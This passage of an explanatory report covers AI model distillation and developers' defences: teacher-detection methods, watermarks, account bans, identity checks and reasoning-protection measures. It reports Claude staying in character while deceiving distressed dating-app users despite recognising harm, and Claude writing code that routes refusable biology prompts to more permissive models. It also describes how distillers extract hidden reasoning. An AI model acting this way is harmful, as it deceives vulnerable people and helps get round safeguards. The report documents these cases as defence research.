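Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family, which they call the reference. They put public test questions to each candidate teacher, then measure how well the suspect and the reference predict its responses. The score for a teacher is

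score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(suspect)

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token on the teacher's text, and a lower loss means better prediction. Suppose the loss on Claude's responses falls from 0.90 in the reference to 0.60 in the suspect, while the loss on GPT's responses falls from 0.85 to 0.70. Claude scores 0.30 and GPT scores 0.15, so Claude is the likelier teacher. The investigator needs the suspect's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate if the company has published the weights.

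The team, which included a researcher from OpenAI, trained 24 small models on responses from three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates almost every time. It also identified DeepSeek's R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven released models that R1 was known to have taught. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

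Those tests assumed that one of the candidates was the teacher, but in a real investigation, the company may have used none of them. The researchers therefore required the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a minimum margin, and required the same result on two sets of questions. They then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the method would identify another model as the teacher.

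| Models tested | Correct teacher named | Wrong teacher named after removal of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students, teacher used in setting the threshold | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Laboratory students, teacher not used in setting the threshold | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Released models taught by R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The five false accusations are the most worrying result, because investigators will often face a teacher model for which nobody has calibrated the test. The zero counts of false alarms are also less reassuring than they look, because even if all 19 tests were independent, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 14 percent would produce no false alarms about one time in 17. A single threshold also transferred badly, classifying 85.5 percent of the laboratory cases correctly but only 53.6 percent of the cases involving released models, where guessing would have scored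 50 percent.

When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method failed to identify R1 for any of the seven models. Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models don't show their full traces, so an outsider would have trouble running this test on them. Anthropic could run it with its own records, using an older Qwen model as the reference for a newer one. In September, Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen, but its account of the campaign includes no such test.

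Rawat and colleagues also examined models whose history is in dispute. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the possible teachers for DeepSeek's R1. R1 also shared o1's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English keyboard set. This fits OpenAI's accusation, but the researchers used a much smaller and older DeepSeek model as the reference, and they call these findings preliminary. R1, whose licence allows distillation, was the leading candidate teacher for Alibaba's later QwQ-32B.

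A later test of OpenAI's own open model, GPT-OSS, used the very old GPT-2 XL as the reference because nothing better was available. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored highest. The score measures resemblance and does not show who copied whom. Taken at face value, the result would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models, but all of these models may instead have learned from o1 or from one another's text.

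Chatbot-written text on the open web causes the same confusion. If the reference and the suspect learned from the same web text, the subtraction cancels much of its effect. But it cannot cancel the effect of newer web text that the company collected between training the two models, which contained more AI-written text. Rawat and colleagues did not test this case, and they leave open what happens when a second model rewrites the teacher's responses or when a student has several teachers.

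A positive result would also not show how much distillation took place. If 32 examples can leave a detectable trace in a small model, the test cannot distinguish a minor experiment from a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can add a watermark to its outputs, a deliberate pattern that a model trained on those outputs learns. The developer later queries the suspect model and looks for the pattern. Because the developer chose the pattern in advance, a match is harder to explain as ordinary resemblance between models.

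Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, hide an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target in the teacher model's reasoning traces. To give an invented example, a few lines in a trace might state that a meaningless code word equals a particular number. A student model trained on enough of these traces tends to give that number when asked about the word, which a model not trained on them would be unlikely to do.

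The researchers put the watermark in 10 percent of the traces and trained three small student models on maths problems. They then counted how often a short series of questions revealed the watermark.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

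Watermarking did not reduce the teacher's accuracy. The watermark remained detectable after three different attempts to remove it, including paraphrasing the traces before training, and all three attempts made the student worse at maths.

These error rates are much lower than the comparison method's, but they come from an easier test. Ma and colleagues calculated each false-alarm rate from 100 trials with different questions, so it measures how often an unlucky set of questions produces a match. Measuring how often the test would accuse an innocent company would require many unrelated models. Ma and colleagues also assumed that the distiller used one teacher, did not know the watermark and trained by imitation. A company that used Claude only to grade its own model's work would have no watermarked traces to learn from.

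In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) use a habit as the watermark. A hidden instruction makes the teacher model end its answers with a follow-up question, such as what the user plans to do with the result. They trained 63 small student models from three model families and had another model judge whether the students had picked up the habit.

| Teacher's answers with the habit | Gemma students | OLMo students | Qwen students |
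|---|---|---|---|
| About 91% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| About 18% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Unmarked teacher | 0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The habit was still easy to detect when the teacher showed it in fewer than one in five answers. Twenty people who chatted with marked and unmarked versions rated them about equally, so a developer might be able to use the watermark without annoying customers. Yang and colleagues did not test what happens if a distiller rewrites the responses before training, which a company preparing a clean dataset might do anyway.

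The low rates of follow-up questions among unmarked students would be weak support for an accusation. Those students were small base models trained on a teacher that rarely asked such questions, but many commercial chatbots ask them because their developers think users like it. An accused company would find it much harder to give an innocent explanation for a meaningless association between a word and a number.

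A company could also pick up a watermark without opening an account. If every Claude user received the same one, some would post marked answers online, and the company could train on those. A developer could reduce this problem by giving each suspicious account pool its own watermark. Finding that watermark in a released model would connect the model to specific accounts, which neither platform logs nor a general watermark can do. In a pool shared through a proxy, however, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi might all have received the same watermark, and the proxy could have sold its logs to someone else.

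### The joint advisory's attributions

The NSA, CISA and FBI state as fact that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) ran distillation campaigns. They give no confidence level for these attributions. They list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted, but cite no logs, accounts or documents as evidence.

Five of the six companies named in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's September report, which adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities and may have supplied some of the agencies' evidence, which makes the overlap weaker confirmation. StepFun appears only in the advisory, so the agencies evidently had other sources. OpenAI may have been one of them, since five of the nine models listed for StepFun are OpenAI's.

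The agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, a detail that suggests somebody had read the requests. Most of the other entries are too general to indicate a source.

The problem with the agencies' dates for DeepSeek extends well beyond GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies list twelve models for the period from late 2024 to mid-2025. Fortune reported at the time that DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Most of the twelve models did not exist when V3 and R1 were released.

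| Models on the agencies' list | Released | Could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updates from spring 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025 | The May 2025 update of R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | Updates from summer 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Updates from August 2025 |
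| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Updates from autumn 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, in its December 2025 version |

OpenAI never released models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The April date applies only if the agencies meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. If "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini, that model came out in July 2024 and could have helped to train the originals.

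DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in late May. Mowshowitz discussed the R1 update in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. If "R1 and V3" includes these updates, Claude 3.7 and the April models fit the stated period. The last four models in the table came out after June 2025. Of these, only Grok 4 might fit, if "mid-2025" includes July. DeepSeek could have used all four for V3.2, whose paper the *'DeepSeek' directory* lists under 2025, but the campaign would then have continued until late in the year.

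So the list makes sense only if the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families and gave the wrong end date. They may have grouped models that DeepSeek used at different times under its two best-known products. DeepSeek could still have distilled every model on the list at some point, but because of the mistake, the list cannot show how it built the original R1, the model that made it famous.

The same problem weakens the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and only two or three of the twelve models were available when DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek also says in the report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so nobody should have read it as the full cost of developing the model.

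The list for Moonshot has smaller errors. It includes one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024 and the agencies date the campaign from mid-2025. A developer's own logs would record exact model names, so the agencies may have worked from less precise material, such as the companies' documents or a summary of them. The list for StepFun is more consistent with the agencies' dates for that campaign, late 2025 to early 2026. The newest model on it is GPT-5.2, which CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, dates to December 2025.

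The agencies also say that the campaigns "likely" took place with the Chinese government's knowledge. Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, but the agencies do not say whether they are using that scale. They make the claim in the summary and again at the start of the attribution section, and offer no evidence for it in either place.

Some public evidence bears on the question indirectly. The Ministry of State Security's warning about transfer stations shows that officials knew about the proxy market by June 2026. By then they could also have read Anthropic's accusations in the press, without knowing whether they were true. CNAS (2026) reports that China's security services have adopted DeepSeek's models, and that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses a DeepSeek model. But a government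 can use a model without knowing where its training data came from.

Direct evidence that the government knew about the campaigns would be something like a company's report to a ministry, or messages in which officials discussed a campaign. The agencies may have such intelligence and good reason to keep it secret. They allege only that the government knew about the campaigns, not that it ordered or paid for them.

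## Banning accounts and checking identities

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network of proxy accounts before banning them, so that it can close the whole network at once, but some operators have come back within days. Some apparently ordinary customers have also lost their accounts because of the identity checks that Anthropic added in 2026.

### From one alert to a joint ban

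Anthropic's handling of the biology research platform that served scientists in unsupported countries followed the usual order of events. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about the institute.

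Investigators traced the request to the platform, which had dozens of life scientists as customers. They found that its developers were using Claude through grey-market resellers and accounts with fake identities. Anthropic then banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and watched for the operator to return.

A developer can also take milder steps while it investigates. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn suspected violators, or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. The company can also block a single request and leave the account open.

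Anthropic says it identifies the organisation behind proxy accounts, instead of banning the accounts one by one, so that it can act more comprehensively. If an operator runs 5,000 accounts and can open 100 new ones a day, banning 100 a day never shrinks the total, but banning all 5,000 at once means the operator needs 50 days to rebuild. Piecemeal bans also give the operator regular clues about which accounts get caught and why.

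However, the developer can ban 5,000 accounts together without knowing which company runs them, as long as it knows the accounts are linked. The company's name helps if it leads investigators to its other accounts, such as a reserve pool that looks unrelated to the banned accounts.

Meanwhile the campaign goes on. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, six days of waiting would have given it more than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined in February. If the operator always returns after a ban, the share of days on which the campaign is running is

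share = t / (t + d)

where t is the number of days before each ban and d is the number of days the operator then needs to get back in. A developer that bans after one day and keeps the operator out for one day halves the campaign. If it waits until the seventh day to find more accounts, it has to keep the operator out for more than a week to do better.

Waiting to ban accounts can still be worthwhile because investigators may learn more. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was running, so it could follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of the new model. Anthropic did not say how long it left the accounts open or whether it restricted them in the meantime. A developer that waits can limit the harm by slowing the accounts down or making their responses less useful for training.

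Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. It says it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts once it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. It probably reserves longer investigations for operators it expects to return.

### Operators who came back

Alibaba returned almost at once by moving to its second pool of accounts, so d in the formula was close to zero. Anthropic either had not yet found the second pool or had not tied it to Alibaba, so the joint ban covered only part of the network. The proxy services also had other customers, including DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so they could stay in business whatever happened to Alibaba.

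The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of the May ban. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. It added a test to the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. The test failed if a prompt that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. After the ban, Claude also helped edit papers from the virus project.

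Because of the ban, the developers had to find new accounts and did more to avoid Claude's safeguards, but they continued the research. When Anthropic published the case in September, it was still banning related accounts as it found them.

OpenAI has had the same problem with influence operations. The June 2025 edition of its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* has a chapter on "recidivist" activity by an operation known as STORM-2035. The October 2025 edition describes the return of another operation, probably Russian, which was using ChatGPT to write prompts for video models.

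Operators who return after a ban sometimes reuse equipment, which can help developers identify them. Anthropic traced the logins of one reseller, whose customers included a scientist working on orthopoxviruses, to proxies that an already banned account farm had used. A developer that keeps records of old campaigns can recognise some new accounts early. This is much harder when an operator changes its proxies, cards and email addresses all at once.

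### A network of dating apps

Developers follow the same steps against other kinds of coordinated abuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

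The apps were aimed at people in the United States. About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were Claude personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell which was which. Messages and matches used up an allowance, and users paid for more with coins bought in the app. The studio told Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The studio's software invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

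The studio recruited the real people as gig workers to do what Claude couldn't, such as appear on a live video call or follow a user back on social media. It paid them for each message, call and follow. For their messages, a smaller model from another developer suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. A third model made the profile pictures.

As with distillation, investigators had to look at the accounts together to see the fraud, because no single conversation revealed it. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and Claude could not see that paying users believed they were talking to a person. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway.

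The studio also got access through Chinese proxy services that supplied and rotated accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, including many throwaway organisations and accounts that employees held directly. It says it often catches such proxy accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't require knowing about the dating app. It does not report how much money users lost, whether anyone warned them, or whether the studio returned.

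OpenAI had dealt with a similar but smaller scheme. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) says the company banned a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. These scammers wrote some prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot for other conversations.

### A false think tank and seven false journalists

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. It called the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre had real local employees who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without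 knowing that they worked for Russians.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, including reports to their superiors. These reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing at the centre, which persuaded OpenAI's investigators that the Russians probably controlled it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of NBC's coverage. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence operations, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that it helped get them caught.

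The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also meddled in local politics. They circulated a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, they released another fake recording, in which a supposed water-company official said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water in La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

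The operators said they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news outlet reported on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland.

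Operators' reports to their superiors are a doubtful source because the operators want to look successful. These operators even asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed, but the official denials and the Polish reaction were public. Based on that evidence, OpenAI rated the campaign in the second-highest category of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to measure how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI had never before disrupted a campaign with that rating.

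The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, all supposedly from the United States or other Western countries. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT* names the American site Daily Kos and the British publication Middle East Monitor among them. Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later removed their pages.

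The articles reached far more people than the operators' social media comments, which few users liked or answered. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that one persona, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but that Instagram's information about the account placed it in Iran. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm working for hire, but could not identify the firm. It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in either campaign.

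In a distillation campaign the main victim is the developer, although people whose stolen cards and keys are used to get access also suffer. In these cases the victims were lonely people paying to talk to software, schools, and newspaper readers, which makes waiting to ban the accounts harder to defend. Each extra day that Anthropic chose to keep watching the dating operation meant about 170,000 more messages to people who had no say in that choice.

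A ban also fixes less of the problem in coordinated abuse than in model extraction. It stops a distiller from collecting more responses, which is most of what the developer wants. But after a ChatGPT account is closed, an article written with it stays on the news site, and a dating-app user still doesn't know that her match was a program. Publishers, app stores and officials have to remove the content and warn the people affected, which they can do only if somebody tells them about the abuse.

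### Passports and selfies

Banned operators can return by opening new accounts, so developers have tried to make this harder. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. In mid-April it began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*, 2026).

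The user has to show a physical document, such as a passport or driving licence. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital licences or student cards, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them.

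Anthropic first described the checks as a response to a small number of suspicious cases. In June a spokesman, Michael Aciman, said they applied to accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave users a chance to appeal instead of losing access outright, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). This use of identity checks is sensible, because even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. By September Anthropic had described a stricter policy. It can demand identification if it detects signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

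Many users disliked giving their documents to Persona in particular. The messaging service Discord had dropped a trial of Persona's age checks after its users objected to an investment in Persona by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance-software company Palantir. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* also reported that security researchers had found some of Persona's code exposed on US government-authorized servers. Persona said it did not work with federal agencies.

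OpenAI uses Persona too, to check the ages of ChatGPT users. In April 2026, Anthropic required a government ID from some Claude users, but neither OpenAI nor Google required one for standard use of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comparison doesn't cover any checks a business might face before buying API access.

OpenAI restricts access by country. It does not allow access from Russia, and RTÉ reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China. Users can often get around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. Both the Russian and the Iranian operators used one. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a pro-Russian group OpenAI banned in August 2026 also used a VPN.

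### Companies with owners in unsupported countries

Chinese companies could also avoid a regional ban by signing up through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally prohibited this. Since September 2025, the company has refused to serve any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the business operates. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for distillation.

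The *Financial Times* expected the change to affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. A commentator quoted by TRT World called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Anthropic specified in its October 2026 policy revision that the restriction covers certain entities incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled in an unsupported region, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026).

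The word "controlled" matters when one company holds a stake in another indirectly. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Dutch firm, which owns 60 percent of a startup in Singapore. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the startup is only 36 percent (60 percent of 60 percent), but it can control the startup through the Dutch firm. Anthropic could therefore refuse the startup even if it used the narrower reading of the 50 percent threshold.

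The ownership restriction is hard to apply because a passport shows who a person is but not who owns their employer. The company that Anthropic linked to MiniMax's proxy service had no visible connection to MiniMax, and a director of such a company could pass an identity check with a valid Singaporean passport. The restriction is most useful after an investigation, when it gives Anthropic a clear reason to close an account without having to prove distillation.

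Anthropic has used its country restrictions in this way in biology. It banned two researchers working with toxins because they had broken its regional rules, although its biology classifier had let most of their work through by design.

### Customers who lost their accounts

In October 2026, users with Russian passports began reporting that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. He used Claude for work and had been charged for another subscription period two days before the ban. Russians living in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

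Anthropic's published restrictions concern places and company ownership, not citizenship. If it banned the man in New Zealand because of his passport, it went beyond those restrictions. But his passport may have been only the last of several signals against him. In a letter to a user in Georgia, Anthropic said that its systems had found many signals of a violation and that staff had reviewed them. The company also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, which could apply to someone who signed up in Russia and then emigrated.

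A blanket ban by nationality seems unlikely, because some users with Chinese passports passed the check. The Russian newspaper Kommersant also reported that some users had verified their identity and kept their access. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer it interviewed, thought Russians were indirect victims of a general campaign against grey-market schemes, since they have to use VPNs and irregular payment methods. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report. Social media posts can't show how common such bans are, because people who pass a check have little reason to write about it.

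A passport is poor evidence of whether Anthropic's regional restriction applies to someone, because it shows citizenship and the restriction depends on location. A residence permit or local utility bill would be more relevant for an emigrant, but would mean handing over another private document.

Some of the banned users were plainly breaking the rules. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) covered complaints from users in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. One had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic was entitled to close his account, but he could reasonably ask why it had accepted his payments for so long.

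How a user can appeal depends on what went wrong. If the system cannot read a user's document, the user gets several more attempts and can then contact Anthropic through a form. A banned user must log in to the closed account and submit a separate appeal, which the safeguards team may investigate. On its help page, Anthropic gives no deadline for a decision and does not promise a specific explanation. The letter to the user in Georgia cited the usage policy but not the part he had broken, so he had little to argue against. Another user wrote on X that he could still export his conversations but that his appeal had failed.

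### Whether identity checks reduce abuse

Anthropic's public descriptions of the checks include no figures on how much abuse the checks have prevented. Alibaba's largest campaign ran from May to July 2026, after the checks began, and the biology platform's operator was registering new identities in the same months. That timing is not encouraging, but Anthropic was checking only a small share of accounts, and nobody knows how many fraudulent accounts it would have faced without the checks.

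The checks could still help by making each account more expensive. Suppose every account needed a false or borrowed identity costing $20, an invented price. The table shows how much this would add to the cost of each exchange in three campaigns.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Identity cost | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | $500,000 | 1.7 cents |
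| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | $30,000 | 7.5 cents |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | $107,600 | 36 cents |

A company of Alibaba's size would hardly notice the extra cost. Moonshot would pay about twenty times as much per exchange because it spread its requests thinly over many accounts, although the figure would fall if the accounts lasted longer than the ten days Anthropic described. Identity checks are therefore a useful addition to volume limits, which catch only accounts that send many requests. But Anthropic asks for identification mainly when an account already looks suspicious, and accounts that send few requests are the least likely to.

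An individual who loses an account may not need a false identity to return. Roman Dushkin, who runs a Russian technology company, told Kommersant that one of his employees lost an account and registered another. The employee did not have to pass an identity check on the new account.

Anthropic could measure the effect of identity checks by checking a random sample of new accounts and comparing how often it later bans them with how often it bans similar unchecked accounts. It may already have some of the data, since The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reported that Anthropic sends some verification requests as spot checks, without any sign of suspicious activity.

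## Making outputs less useful for training rivals

Bans and identity checks limit how many responses a distiller can collect. Developers can also change the responses to make them less useful as training data, which researchers call an output-level defence. Because customers and distillers receive the same text, a change that makes a response harder to learn from may also make it less useful to read. If a developer applies the change only to suspected distillers, it will sometimes affect legitimate customers by mistake.

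### Summaries instead of reasoning

The most common defence is to hide the reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a model's full answer but only a summary of its reasoning, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). For the bus problem, a summary might read "converted the journey time to hours and minutes, then added it to the departure time". This lets a customer follow the method without giving a student model the calculations to train on.

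Coding agents also reveal some of their reasoning in the short notes they write between tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. According to a security blog's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to replace Claude Fable 5's notes with shorter paraphrases when they are between 50 and 500 tokens long.

This affects honest customers too. In a forum post, *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer cited Amazon's user guide for the feature and complained that it applied to everyone, with no way to opt out. A programmer who watches Fable work may be reading Haiku's version of what Fable wrote, because only the text that ends a turn is sure to appear as Fable wrote it.

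Anthropic tested its summaries by training base models on real transcripts. It counted distillation as successful if the distiller obtained at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and a model trained on them improved at agentic coding, hacking or biology tasks. The summaries clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

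The quality of each response matters because a rival could still collect more than the threshold of 10,000 transcripts after a large cut in volume. Suppose, for illustration, that each agentic transcript contains 100 exchanges. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would then make about 1.5 million transcripts. If Anthropic's new methods cut that number by 99 percent, the top of its estimate, about 15,000 transcripts would remain, still above the threshold.

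### Encrypted reasoning and preserved thinking

Claude's API also returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". Customers cannot read the block, but their software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers have nevertheless recovered some of this reasoning.

Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers commonly edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. In response, Anthropic's API now checks that everything before a thinking block, including the messages, available tools and system prompt (the customer's standing instructions), is the same as when Claude produced the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Customers can choose to have the API remove the block instead, and Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

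Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because new accounts had the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. The check covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Older accounts remain exempt on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a proxy service probably values an old account more than a new one.

Some ordinary software also edits earlier messages. A long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert reminders, or change its tools partway through a job. Anthropic has built approved ways to do these things, but customers have to adapt their programs to use them. Those who instead let the API remove the blocks may use significantly more output tokens. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything.

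On four recent models, Anthropic also ties each thinking block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. An operator who loses an account can still open another and upload the saved conversations, but Claude will no longer receive the reasoning in them. If a customer's transcript leaks, the rule also prevents a stranger from using it to recover private information from the hidden reasoning.

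None of this protects the final answers. A distiller that wants working code, or grades for its own model's attempts, can still collect them.

### Antidistillation sampling

Some researchers would leave the reasoning visible but make it harmful to learn from. In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher model chooses each token. A model normally picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make a student model worse. The teacher picks token v with probability

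P(v) = (1/Z) · exp[ log p(v)/τ + λ·Δ(v) ]

where

- p(v) is the probability the teacher would normally give to v, given the prompt and the text so far;
- τ is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises;
- Δ(v) is an estimate of how fast a student's loss on a set of test problems would rise if it trained on v, and is negative for a token that would help the student;
- λ is the strength of the defence, and setting it to zero gives ordinary sampling;
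- Z is the sum of the exponential term over all possible tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 60 percent to a token that begins a clear step and 40 percent to one that begins a confusing step. If τ and λ are both 1, and Δ is −0.5 for the clear token and +0.5 for the confusing one, the probabilities become 36 and 64 percent, so the teacher now usually begins the confusing step.

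The developer does not know which student the distiller will train, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in model, called a proxy. Trying a training step on every possible token would take far too long. The developer instead makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights slightly in the direction that increases its loss. Then

Δ(v) ≈ [log r(v) − log q(v)] / ε

where q(v) is the original proxy's probability for v, r(v) is the worsened copy's probability, and ε is a small number that sets how far the weights moved. A token that the worsened copy finds more likely gets a positive score. The shortcut works because, for very small steps, both calculations give the product of the same two gradients (the directions in weight space that most increase the loss and the probability of v).

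The method also makes the teacher worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on school maths problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 percent when the teacher's fell by 20 percent. Few customers would accept that many extra mistakes to protect the developer from its rivals. Ma and colleagues add that when the method is strong enough to hinder distillation, the text is often unnatural or incoherent.

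### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma and colleagues, who also used rewriting to insert watermarks, let the teacher finish before changing anything:

1. The teacher solves the problem and writes its reasoning as usual.
2. An assistant model rewrites the reasoning so that it is worse for training, but keeps it coherent and leaves the answer correct.
3. The customer receives the rewritten reasoning and the answer.

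In the simplest version, the researchers told the assistant in plain language what they wanted. In a stronger version, they had another model propose several instructions, trained proxy students on the traces that each instruction produced, and scored it by

score = average of [accuracy after original traces − accuracy after rewritten traces]

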